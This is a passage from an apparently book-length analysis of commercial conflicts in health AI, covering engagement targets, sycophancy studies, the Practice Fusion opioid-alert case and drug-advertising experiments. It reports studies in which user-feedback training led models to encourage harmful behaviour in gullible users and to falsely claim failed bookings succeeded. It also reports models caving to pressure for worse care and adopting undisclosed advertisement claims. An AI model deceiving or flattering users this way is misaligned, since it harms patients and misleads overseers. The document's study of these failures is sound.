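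Ratings can also go straight into training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, list the attractions for developers: users' ratings are free, while paid raters cost money; satisfied users use the product more; and the model can adapt to individual tastes. The ratings become one of several scores that the developer adds up, roughly

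$$r = w_1\, r_{\text{correct}} + w_2\, r_{\text{safe}} + w_3\, r_{\text{liked}}.$$

If engineers raise $w_3$ far enough, an answer can gain more by being liked than it loses by being wrong.

Managers also set targets for engagement. For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025. That October, a memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. More use means more subscriptions and, where a product carries advertising, more advertising income.

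### The same question every evening

In a hypothetical case, a man with health anxiety has a twitching eyelid. His doctor has examined him and found nothing wrong. Every evening he asks a chatbot whether the twitch could be a sign of a brain tumour.

The chatbot could give either of two accurate answers. It could explain why the twitch is harmless, point out that he has asked before and that repeated checking may be adding to his worry, and suggest treatment for the anxiety. Or it could go through his symptoms again, sympathetically, and tell him that nothing he describes today sounds like a tumour. Suppose the first answer has a one in five chance of settling the worry each time he reads it, so he asks about five times in all. The second calms him until the next day, so he asks 30 times a month. He might well rate the second answer higher, because he feels better straight away.

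Now suppose that 2% of users are like him and that everyone else uses the chatbot on six days a month whichever way it answers. The average number of days of use per person is

$$\underbrace{0.98\times6+0.02\times5}_{\text{settling answer}}=5.98 \qquad\qquad \underbrace{0.98\times6+0.02\times30}_{\text{soothing answer}}=6.48$$

The soothing version raises daily use by about 8%, above a 5% target, and the whole increase comes from the people it keeps anxious. The company could choose this version without anyone there knowing that these people exist, because the test results would show only that users prefer it and return to it more often.

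Under the counterfactual test, an objective that rewards the man's return is non-therapeutic, because the company would have no reason to select for his return if it gained nothing from it. Ratings are a less clear case. A charity with no interest in retention might also train on thumbs-up ratings and end up with the soothing answer, because it mistook relief for recovery.

The settling answer also has risks. He might find it cold and take his question to another chatbot, or he might later have a new symptom that deserves attention. The company cannot tell from its records whether a man left because he recovered or because he was irritated.

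### Models that learned whom to please

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a developer trains a model on user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or down. The researchers then trained the model towards the conversations users liked and away from those they disliked, and repeated the cycle.

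In one setting, the model acted as a therapist. Users told it about urges such as taking drugs and rewarded it for encouraging those urges, which it learned to do within a few rounds. In another, the model tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

Not all therapy clients would reward bad advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users who would. Background details suggested that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while advising the other 98% appropriately. This policy maximises reward because it earns approval from both groups. The model still learned to target the susceptible users when the researchers removed the explicit statement that they were gullible.

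The usual checks didn't work well. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with or pleasing users at the expense of accuracy or their interests). Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead. When a model was made to write out its reasoning before it answered, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, which could have reassured a reviewer.

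These results come from simulations in which the researchers decided that some users would reward harmful advice and gave the model clues to who they were. They describe one setting, in which the simulated user enjoys the harmful action and then rates the chatbot more highly, as unrealistic. The models are old, although the problem also appeared in Google's larger Gemma 2. The reasoning about averages still applies to health. A small group that rewards bad advice can change how a model treats that group without changing how it treats anyone else, and people who talk to a chatbot about their health reveal a lot about how vulnerable they are.

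El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated audiences of customers, voters and social media users. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, 20 simulated people chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. Misleading or harmful content rose in nine out of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The headline figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, reflects a rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts for one model. For the other, disinformation fell from 7.78% to as little as 5.53%. False claims in sales pitches rose from 0.91% to at most 1.43% for the first model, and from 2.28% to at most 2.60% for the second.

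These amounts are small, and none of the tasks involved medical advice. But people noticed the gains in appeal. When El and Zou showed human participants pairs of sales pitches, the participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. The company says the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

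According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In the formula above, $w_3$ went up and the other weights counted for less. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement, attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

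Before the release, the automated evaluations looked good and users in the A/B test liked the model, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results. It relied on the results and released the model, which it now says was the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that, according to four employees, this version stood out among the candidates partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's account mentions only "usage patterns" among the things it measures. The reporters also say that OpenAI went back to a version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also called too sycophantic. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to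 hospital and three died. These cases don't establish that flattery caused the crises, since some of the people may have been falling ill already.

The company responded with GPT‑5, released that August, which was less validating. Stanford psychiatrists who compared it with GPT‑4o found it better at detecting mental health problems, but some users complained that it was cold. The October memo with the 5% goal came with a message to staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. When OpenAI retired GPT‑4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a revolt among the 0.1% of users who still chose it every day. Lange's point about the duty of loyalty is that correcting a model's behaviour can improve its answers without removing the developer's interest in engagement, so the developer makes its next decision under the same conflict.

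### Agreement in advice about health

It might seem that people would notice flattery and mark it down. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found the opposite. They had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half of them got a version that the researchers had made sycophantic. On seven-point scales, those participants ended up 1.03 points more convinced that they were in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9% higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. An A/B test on ratings and return visits would have picked this version. (Willingness to return is not the same as returning, and the conflicts weren't medical.)

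The best evidence on medical advice concerns family caregivers. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) uses 450 cases based on clinical guidelines and reference materials, divided equally between older adults, children and animals. In each case, a simulated caregiver asks a model for advice over up to five turns. The study keeps the patient's condition fixed and varies whether the caregiver states a preference for a clinically worse option, and whether the caregiver presses the model in one of five ways, such as by expressing fear or guilt, claiming to know the patient best or stressing how hard the care would be to manage.

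The table shows how often advice became inappropriate by the fifth turn, among cases where the model's first answer to a neutral question was appropriate.

| Model | Neutral questions | Pressure only | Worse preference only | Pressure and worse preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 6.0% | 33.9% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 6.3% | 32.7% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 20.2% | 44.4% | 51.2% |
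| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 22.9% | 70.2% | 62.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 34.4% | 37.5% | 39.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 46.1% | 74.9% | 83.3% |

Pressure without a stated preference added 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points, while a stated preference for worse care added 10.0 to 51.1. When caregivers asked for the right care, the rates stayed close to those for neutral questions, so the larger increase came from the preference for worse care and not from stating a preference at all.

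Most models resisted the caregiver's preference at first but gave in when the caregiver asked again. Claude Sonnet 5's rate of giving in was 7.1% after its first answer and 42.0% after its second. In one conversation, it offered acid-suppressing medicine for a baby's ordinary spit-up while still listing the clinical objections. Of the pressures combined with a preference, practical difficulty was the most effective on every model, and it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to 65.2%. Giving in to practical difficulty may sometimes be less blameworthy than it looks, because a good doctor also changes a plan that a family can't carry out.

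The true effect is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Another language model judged the answers, and it found a larger effect than the two medical trainees who checked a sample. On the conversations that allowed a direct comparison, a worse preference added 46.7 points by the model's judgments, but 20.0 and 16.7 points by the trainees'. The simulated caregivers were also more persistent than many real ones.

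Mishra and colleagues then took 112 of the cases about older adults and had either the patient or the patient's adult child express the same preference. The preference added 35.4 points when it came from the patient and 33.4 when it came from the child, a difference well within chance. This is troubling because a patient's preference is at least evidence of what she values, and sometimes a reason to accept a treatment that guidelines rank lower, while her child's preference for less trouble is neither. The models asked about the patient's own wishes, or suggested checking them, in only 12.6% of the answers where the advice became inappropriate.

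Instructing the models to put the patient's care first helped somewhat. In the cases about children that included both pressure and a worse preference, it reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 40.1% to 32.4% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 56.7% to 42.1%.

None of this shows that training for engagement caused the models to give way. Developers also train models to follow instructions, and a model that follows them too readily would behave in much the same way. But a company that chose among these models by caregiver satisfaction would have little reason to prefer the ones that did not give way.

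### Companions and therapy chatbots

Engagement may be a poor measure of whether a chatbot benefits its users. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The MIT Media Lab cautions that these are correlations. Lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often, so heavy use could be a result of their trouble rather than its cause.

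Following people over time helps a little with this problem. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) analysed 439 users of social chatbots at two points in time and found that sustained companionship use predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. The sample included 108 people who had stopped by the second survey, whose use the researchers counted as zero. A company's figures on active users would leave these people out, whether they stopped because they felt better or because the chatbot was useless to them. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to use a companion, so people whose friendships were fading for other reasons might show the same pattern.

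Use and benefit could be related differently in a chatbot built for mental health. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) followed users of one called Ash through their first four weeks. The researchers rightly asked whether engagement was associated with better functioning at week four, after adjusting for each person's starting point. They also monitored users for inflated self-perception, a possible harm of too much validation. But they compared users with their own earlier selves, and people tend to download a mental health app at a bad moment. Many would feel better a month later without it. Four weeks is also too short to tell a helpful habit from a lasting dependence. The researchers describe their findings as preliminary.

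### When doctors are the users

Doctors also rate products and return to them. OpenEvidence's rapid growth shows that doctors find it worth opening, but it doesn't show whether it changes their minds when they are wrong.

In a hypothetical set of cases, each with two possible diagnoses, a doctor's first diagnosis is right 90% of the time. One AI assistant always agrees with her. Another reaches its own conclusion and is right 85% of the time, with errors unrelated to hers.

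| Per 100 cases | Always agrees | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant is right | 90 | 85 |
| Assistant agrees with the doctor | 100 | 78 |
| Doctor is wrong and the assistant disagrees | 0 | 8.5 |
| Doctor is right and the assistant disagrees | 0 | 13.5 |

The first assistant scores better on both accuracy and agreement, but it is useless. The second gives her a chance to catch 8.5 of her 10 errors. But when it disagrees with her, it is wrong more than half the time, and each disagreement takes up her time, so a busy doctor might reasonably find it annoying. If the developer trains on her ratings, or keeps whichever version she opens more often, the product may become more like the first assistant.

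Alerts have a similar problem when a hospital judges them by how often doctors accept them. Suppose an alert recommends a kidney test. In 100 visits the doctor was going to order it anyway and accepts every alert. In another 100 she has overlooked it, and accepts 30. Software tuned for acceptance would show the alert only in the first group, where it achieves a perfect rate and changes nothing. In the second group the rate is 30%, and 30 patients get a test that they would otherwise have missed. The useful quantity is

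$$\text{tests ordered with the alert} - \text{tests ordered without it},$$

which is zero in the first group and 30 in the second. A hospital can estimate it by withholding the alert in a small, random share of visits, as long as missing the test once would do little harm.

A very low acceptance rate is still a good reason to look into an alert, because doctors already ignore a large share of safety notifications and an alert that nobody accepts wastes their attention. In *A User-Focused Transdisciplinary Research Agenda for AI-Enabled Health Tech Governance*, Arney, Senges and colleagues (2019) warned of bombarding clinicians with notifications they can't act on, and added that too many might also leave patients anxious and guilty about not living perfectly. But rewarding people for raising the acceptance rate creates a problem, because the easiest way to raise it is to tell doctors what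 they already think.

### The case for counting use

The obvious defence of measuring engagement is that a tool can't help people who don't use it. An excellent depression program that people abandon after two days may do less good than a mediocre one that they finish. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This defence is partly right. People do tend to drop products that waste their time, and a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI says. Someone with diabetes who checks her meals against her blood sugar may need to use an app every day for years.

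Developers also have little feedback besides ratings and usage data. A rating arrives within seconds, but it takes ten years to see whether a stroke was prevented, and the company will probably never learn the result.

Another argument is based on respect for people's choices. When OpenAI's staff debated in 2020 whether to let the companion app Replika use the company's technology, some argued that adults should be free to do as they wanted. The people who protested the loss of GPT‑4o knew what they liked, and it would be presumptuous to tell all of them that the model was bad for them.

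This defence justifies measuring engagement, but it is much weaker as a case for maximising it, because use tracks value best when nobody is trying to increase use by other means. Once a team is working towards 5% more daily users, part of any increase will come from whatever brings people back most easily, which for the man with the twitching eyelid is a soothing answer. The argument from respect also assumes that people can see what they are choosing. The man knows that tonight's answer made him feel better, but he can't see that another answer might have ended the worry by the weekend.

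### Telling benefit from dependence

Engagement figures can't distinguish benefit from dependence unless someone also measures health.

| | Health improves | Health doesn't improve |
|---|---|---|
| Use falls | The patient no longer needs the tool | The patient gave up on it |
| Use stays high | The tool may be a continuing help | The patient may be dependent on it |

A retention chart shows whether patients keep using an AI tool, but not whether their health improves. To measure improvement, a developer or clinic needs an outcome from outside the conversation, such as a symptom questionnaire, days missed from work, blood pressure or visits to the emergency department. It also has to follow patients after they stop using the tool, because those who got better and those who didn't both disappear from the usage data.

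A patient's outcome doesn't establish whether using the tool helped her, because she may be improving for other reasons or may have been getting worse before she started. Randomly assigning patients to different versions would help. If one version raises use and leaves health unchanged, the extra use probably isn't worth much to the patient. The analysis should look separately at the heaviest users and at people with conditions such as health anxiety, because a group making up 2% of users can account for the whole increase in use while barely affecting average health.

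When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. One would expect such messages whether the companions had been helping users or users had become dependent on them. To help distinguish the two, researchers could also ask volunteers to stop using a chatbot for two weeks, at random times, and compare how they do with how they were before they ever used it. Distress during the pause proves little by itself, since people can also miss something that helps them. It is a bad sign if they do worse during the pause than before they started, or if the chatbot had never made them better off than similar people without it. People at risk of suicide should not be included in such a test.

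Simpler measures would have helped the man who was worried about his eyelid. A developer could count how often a person repeats a question after getting an adequate answer, and treat a rising count as a fault. It could also ask the man for a rating a month later, when he can judge whether he is less worried.

Lange points out that a user who reads one exchange at a time can't detect a drift over months, while a developer can see it in the combined records of many users. He argues that the developer therefore has a duty to look for it. He concedes that looking gives the company more power over its users, because it would have to monitor them more closely. In the case of the man with the eyelid, a company that benefits when he comes back would hold a record of every evening he was afraid.

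## Advertising and sponsorship in clinical software

A company that profits from repeat visits wants patients to return, but it may not care which drug they take. When a drug maker pays the owner of clinical software, the owner gains from advice that favors that drug maker. If a rival later pays more, the owner gains from different advice. The best-documented case did not involve a chatbot or machine learning.

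### A free record system and an opioid maker

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free electronic medical record software. Tens of thousands of clinicians used it during millions of patient visits a month. The company earned part of its income from drug companies that paid it to create alerts. In January 2020 Practice Fusion admitted taking a kickback, an illegal payment for steering business, from a maker of extended-release opioids, which are highly addictive painkillers that release their dose slowly. Under an agreement that deferred its prosecution, the company accepted as true the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which describes the deal from the first sales talks onward.

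Those talks began in autumn 2013. One early idea was to use the software to check whether patients were suitable for long-term opioid treatment, including whether they had a history of substance abuse. The two companies did not pursue that idea and instead built an alert to sell more of the drug maker's opioids.

By March 2015 doctors had grown wary of high doses, and the average dose of the drug maker's leading product was falling. Practice Fusion's sales staff proposed an alert based on the "brand objectives" of the maker's three extended-release products. It would target patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous but earned the maker less. In one version of the staff's model, the alert would bring in 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. They calculated a return of 5.8 to 7.8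 times the cost. They left these figures out of the written proposal and planned to present them in person. One executive wrote that the goal was to "sell it as a study" while drawing on the maker's commercial budget.

The contract took effect on 1 March 2016. The drug maker agreed to pay $959,700, of which $815,100 was for work on the alert and $144,600 was for an analysis of past records. The contract stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage use of the maker's products. But the notes of a design call defined success as increased prescriptions of those products, with the word "APPROPRIATELY" added in capitals. Two months later, a Practice Fusion employee remarked that the client kept coming back to "Rx lift", meaning more prescriptions, as the main objective.

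### What the doctors saw

The software followed fixed rules. The first alert encouraged the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from zero to ten. The second suggested a longer pain questionnaire if the patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. The third called for a treatment plan if the patient had reported four or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire. A menu then offered nine options, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, referral to a specialist and "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)".

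The menu was slanted in which options it contained and when it appeared. The options were in alphabetical order and none was labeled "recommended", so an auditor looking for a slanted ranking would have found nothing wrong. The menu offered extended-release opioids to patients with moderate pain, patients who had never taken an opioid, and patients with only two separate complaints of short-term pain within three months. The maker's leading product was labeled only for pain severe enough to need around-the-clock treatment when other treatments were inadequate.

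Two weeks after the contract took effect, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. It recommended other treatments over opioids, and immediate-release opioids first when doctors did start them. Staff at both companies read the guideline while designing the alert but left its recommendations out.

Marketing staff also edited the alert. The drug maker's director of electronic marketing proposed a box that doctors could tick to record that they had started an extended-release opioid, expecting it to prompt them to reassess the treatment. A Practice Fusion sales director, who was not a physician and earned a commission on the deal, sent back a draft that listed extended-release opioids as a treatment. The company's chief medical officer approved the change despite having no experience of treating pain or prescribing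 these drugs.

The counterfactual test is usually hard to run from outside, but here the emails come close to showing the result. The company considered two alerts for the same software and patients. It passed over one that would have protected people from opioid abuse and chose one meant to increase a sponsor's sales. That alert had already been running for well over a year when Char and colleagues warned in 2018 that designers might secretly steer doctors towards profitable drugs.

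### One patient in 2,700

The alert ran from 6 July 2016 until spring 2019 and fired about 230 million times, so the drug maker paid less than half a cent per alert. By the end of November 2016 it had already reached 7.5 million patients and 97,000 clinicians. To bring in the 2,777 extra patients that Practice Fusion had projected, it needed to change the treatment of only

$$\frac{2{,}777}{7{,}500{,}000}\approx\frac{1}{2{,}700}$$

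of those patients, or one patient for every 35 clinicians. Most of the doctors could have used the software for years without the alert changing any of their prescriptions, and the sponsor would still have got its return. A doctor who says that such alerts never affect her may well be right about herself.

The number of prescriptions the alert caused is less certain. Practice Fusion admitted that it led to additional ones, and that clinicians who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. But the alert appeared for patients in pain, so the doctors who saw it would probably have prescribed more painkillers than other doctors anyway. In December 2016 the company told the drug maker that prescriptions were shifting from immediate-release to extended-release opioids, again without a control group.

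The same presentation compared patients' outcomes on different kinds of treatment. Extended-release opioids came last, with 39.17% of patients reporting less pain afterwards. These patients may already have been in the worst condition, so the figure doesn't prove that the drugs worked badly, but a vendor whose objective was pain relief would have wanted to find out whether they did. After that meeting, a lawyer for the drug maker considered pausing the programme because it had not had a proper legal review, but it continued for more than two years.

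Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* divides this into a criminal fine of $25.4 million, the forfeiture of nearly $1 million, and about $118.6 million in civil settlements. The total does not cover the opioid alert alone, because the civil settlements also resolved claims that the company had lied to get its software certified and had taken kickbacks for thirteen other sponsored alerts. Those claims remain allegations. The agreement also required Practice Fusion to publish documents about its conduct on a public website and to hire an independent organisation that must approve any sponsored alert before it goes live.

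The agreement did not ban sponsored alerts, and a ban might have gone too far. While Practice Fusion was seeking the opioid maker's business, it sent the company news stories about an alert that a vaccine manufacturer had paid for. A reminder that a patient is due for a vaccine could benefit her no matter who pays for it. A reviewer would have to ask whether clinicians with no stake would have chosen the same trigger and options. They might have for a vaccine on the standard schedule, but not for the opioid menu, which conflicted with the federal guideline already in place.

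### Advertisements beside the answer

OpenEvidence, the AI search tool for clinicians, has a similar business model. Doctors in the United States use it for free, and advertisers pay for it. Investors valued the company at $12 billion in January 2026. It has withdrawn from the European Union and the United Kingdom, so questions about its advertising now mostly concern the United States. Its advertisements can reach doctors while they are choosing a treatment, which is presumably a large part of what drug companies are paying for.

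Selling advertising space beside an answer is different from letting a sponsor edit the answer, and the Practice Fusion case is not evidence that OpenEvidence lets sponsors edit its answers. But a doctor reading the screen cannot tell whether the program that wrote the answer was also given the advertisement as input.

ChatGPT now carries advertising too. *Advertising and large language models* (Crossman, Weng and colleagues, 2026) summarises OpenAI's public position. The company began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026, for users of its free plan and its low-cost Go plan. It said that it labels advertisements and separates them from the main answer, that they do not influence the answers, and that it does not give users' conversations to advertisers. When it announced its advertising plans in January, OpenAI also said that advertisements would not be eligible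 to appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics.

These are the company's own statements, and the last one depends heavily on what "near" means. A question about a blood pressure of 148 over 92 is plainly about health. If the same woman asks a week later for low-salt recipes or a cheap home monitor, that request could count as health or as shopping. An advertiser would value the second question almost as much as the first, because what she has already told the chatbot shows why she is asking.

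*Advertising in AI systems* (2025) distinguishes advertisements prepared in advance from generative ones, where the sponsor changes the answer itself because the model writes its response from both the user's question and information the sponsor supplied. It also describes a less obvious method called paid visibility, in which commercial influence leads a system to feature some sources of knowledge over others. A doctor might then see no advertisement, only an accurate answer with five genuine citations that somebody paid to show her. The dermatology experiment suggests that such citations could sway her.

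### Twelve models and a drug advertisement

In November 2026, Mahmud Omar of Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, and his colleagues published the largest experiment so far on drug advertising and AI advice, in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They tested twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 33 clinical scenarios and collected 258,559 responses. Physicians wrote the scenarios, and each model got a scenario either alone or straight after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement, with the same patient details and treatment options (Shryock 2026, *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*).

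In the main experiment the model had to choose one of four named drugs. The advertisement described its product but did not ask the model to recommend it, according to Jeannot (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*, a physician's summary of the paper. Without the advertisement, the models picked the drug in question 35.0% of the time. With it, they picked it 47.6% of the time. If advertisements never put a model off a drug, then about one in five of the responses that would have named another drug switched to the advertised one:

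$$\frac{47.6-35.0}{100-35.0}\approx 0.19.$$

The average hides large differences. In four combinations of model and scenario, the advertised drug went from 0% of choices to 100%. Jeannot reports that two of the four involved dapagliflozin for heart failure. That drug is a standard treatment for the condition, so the reversal may not have made the advice any worse. He also gives the results by developer:

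| Developer | Increase in choices of the advertised drug |
|---|---|
| Google, three Gemini models | More than 20 percentage points |
| OpenAI models | 3 to 18 points |
| Anthropic, three most advanced Claude models | No clear effect |

ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds* reports the same ranking of developers, based on an earlier public version of the research. The models dated from February 2026, and all three companies have released newer ones since, so the ranking may already be out of date. Some models' recommendations hardly changed, which matters more than the ranking because it means the effect is avoidable in language models.

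The advertisements for supplements without good evidence, or for a drug that was clearly worse than the alternatives, had no clear effect. The systems were swayed when several options were acceptable, as the model $U+\lambda R$ would predict for a small outside interest. However, that model assumes a system that gives some weight to another party's gain. Nobody had built or told these systems to favour a sponsor, and a paragraph of promotional text in the input was enough to sway them.

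In a further experiment, the models wrote their answers freely. HealthDay (2026) reports that answers which chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% in the other answers. Only 29.9% of the answers disclosed the advertisement. Jeannot reports that this share ranged from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6, and that the models' expressed confidence did not change. A doctor reading one of these answers would usually have seen a sound recommendation supported by plausible reasons taken from a drug company's marketing.

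A claim in an advertisement may be true, so repeating it isn't always a fault. A model that leans towards one drug will also mention that drug's merits, some of which will appear in the advertisement. This probably accounts for part of the gap between 52.7% and 19.4%.

The experiment's main limit is that Omar and colleagues put the advertisement into the model's input, directly before the question. If a product instead displays the advertisement beside the answer and the model never receives its text, the experiment does not show whether that product's answers are slanted. Each test also used a single advertisement and a single question, and Jeannot notes that the researchers did not test specialised medical tools. They also did not examine whether the changed advice altered what doctors prescribed or what happened to patients.

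Even if a product keeps its advertising separate from the model, promotional text can still reach the model. A chatbot that searches the web may retrieve a drug company's page, or a patient may paste in a leaflet and ask whether the drug would suit her. In these cases no advertiser has paid the chatbot's owner, who therefore has no conflict of interest and may believe that the chatbot's answers are independent.

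### When the instructions favour a sponsor

Other experiments looked at what happens when the owner does take the sponsor's side. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers had chatbots recommend books, some of them sponsored. When the researchers only placed sponsored books among the options, the chatbots described them like the others on all seven language features measured. Chatbots told to persuade used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others. They also wrote 29 to 67 more words about each sponsored book, depending on the version of the instructions.

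The slant came much more from how the chatbot described competing books than from outright invention, which was rare (3 percentage points). It added caveats and warnings to the other books far more often (a gap of 55 points) and was more likely to describe them flatly (a gap of 42). Occasionally it presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

An assistant could treat drugs in the same way without saying anything false. It might describe the sponsored combination pill as convenient and well studied, but say that plain amlodipine "can cause swollen ankles in some patients". That is also true of a combination pill that contains amlodipine, though the other ingredient may reduce the swelling. The reader would come away preferring the sponsored pill, even though both descriptions are accurate.

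The chatbots described sponsored books neutrally unless someone told them to sell, while many of the models in Omar's drug advertisement experiment shifted their choices without any such instruction. These results seem to conflict, but the book researchers compared wording, and Omar's team compared choices. The drug advertisements also contained arguments for the product, whereas a book merely placed on a list may come with none. Sales copy may influence a model more than the fact of sponsorship does, but neither experiment was designed to separate the two.

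Flight booking is a cleaner test of whether an assistant serves its user, because a traveller's interests are easy to state. In April 2026 Wu and colleagues reported experiments on whether chat assistants recommend sponsored flights. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), by another team, soon repeated all four experiments on twelve models. Ten openly available models recommended the sponsored option 46.9% of the time, and two OpenAI models did so 53.0% of the time. When the user also asked for a neutral comparison table, in a request of roughly two dozen words, the rates fell to 1.0% and 0% respectively.

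That remedy is simple, and its success suggests that the models already had the information for a fair comparison. It would work less well in medicine. A traveller can pick the cheaper of two flights from a table, but a patient who sees amlodipine, a combination pill and two other classes of drug side by side still doesn't know which is best for someone who takes ibuprofen most days. Her doctor could make better use of the table, provided that it included the option of stopping the ibuprofen. A table limits what a system can say about each option, but the system still chooses which options to list.

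People also have to think of asking. If one user in twenty requested a table, the overall rate for the ten open models would fall only from 46.9% to

$$0.95\times46.9\%+0.05\times1.0\%\approx44.6\%.$$

The same paper treats harmful sponsored products as an exception, where neither educating users nor comparison sites would solve the problem. Many medical products suit some patients and harm others, and patients often cannot tell which group they are in.

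### Preferences that nobody paid the owner for

A model may favour a brand even when no advertisement is present. Wanjek (2026), in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*, reports on a study in *Nature Health* led by Daiju Ueda of Osaka Metropolitan University. Five leading models strongly favoured particular drug products over others with the same active ingredient. The favoured products tended to be better known and more visible online. The models' preferences often differed from what doctors prescribe, and in a simulation they substantially increased spending on medicines.

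Products with the same active ingredient should mostly have the same effect, so the harm here is financial. Under the counterfactual test this looks like an error, since the models' owners gain nothing when a chatbot names a famous brand. The likely explanation is that models learn from internet text, where decades of marketing have made some names more common than others. Drug makers paid for that text before chatbots existed, and they meant it for human readers.

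Companies and clinicians now have a reason to write for AI models as well as for people. Crossman and colleagues, writing about eye care, worry that those with enough money could flood the web with favourable articles, reviews and exaggerated achievements, and that a model would treat the volume as agreement. They argue that a search engine at least shows the user several sources to compare, while a chatbot combines them into one confident answer. One of their examples is a patient who asks for the best retinal surgeon in Australia. They offer no experimental evidence, but the incentive is clear. The practice would harm the chatbot's owner, who would have no part in it.

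*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) extends the idea of a nudge from people to AI models, which may respond to wording in ways that human readers don't notice or don't mind. One of its three main experiments used drug labels from DailyMed, a public American database. The researchers told a model to act as a "clinical prescribing oracle" that reads a label and answers only whether to prescribe the drug. The model was to say yes if the label gave a clear use for a real condition, in informative text, and if a general practitioner could reasonably consider the drug. It was to say no if the entry looked incomplete or highly specialised. The researchers then compared labels from an earlier and a later period.

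If two drugs work equally well, a model that follows instructions like these is more likely to accept the one whose maker described its use more fully. Unlike real clinical assistants, this model judged labels in isolation, without considering a patient. Companies also have limited freedom to reword a label, because regulators approve the text. They have far more freedom with web pages, press releases and the abstracts of studies they sponsor, all of which an assistant may retrieve.

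An edit that makes a drug's label clearer could help a doctor find the right dose and also make an AI system more likely to recommend the drug. As with other nudges, to judge the edit one would have to know whether the company would have made it if no AI system were going to read the label.

*Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* reviewed direct tests of commercial steering by AI systems. It identified two studies in consumer health, and neither demonstrated systematic steering. It found stronger evidence of steering in other fields. Seven models that wrote computer code consistently preferred certain providers' services, and sometimes replaced the service the user had specified without telling them. Models that recommended AI products ranked those linked to their own maker about 0.2 positions higher than the products' test results justified, a small effect. Two studies are too few to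 settle the question for health, but they are a reason not to assume that the chatbots people use today are already promoting drugs to their users.

### The precedent of medical journals

Defenders of advertising in clinical software can point to medical journals, which have carried drug advertisements for well over a century. Few people conclude as a result that the research articles are worthless. The advertisements help to pay for the journals, and readers know what an advertisement is.

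A journal, however, prints the same advertisement for every reader, so rival companies can see it and complain if it exaggerates. USC Schaeffer Center's *Assessing the case against direct to consumer drug advertisements* argues similarly that drug advertising to the public has to match the approved label and balance benefits against risks, and that it is more transparent than a salesperson's private talk with a doctor because anyone can see it. But Public Citizen (2026), a consumer campaign group, argues in a petition that such advertising leads to prescriptions that would not otherwise have been written, undermines informed decisions and has no measurable benefit for public health. Some of those extra prescriptions may have been needed, so the first point doesn't settle the dispute by itself.

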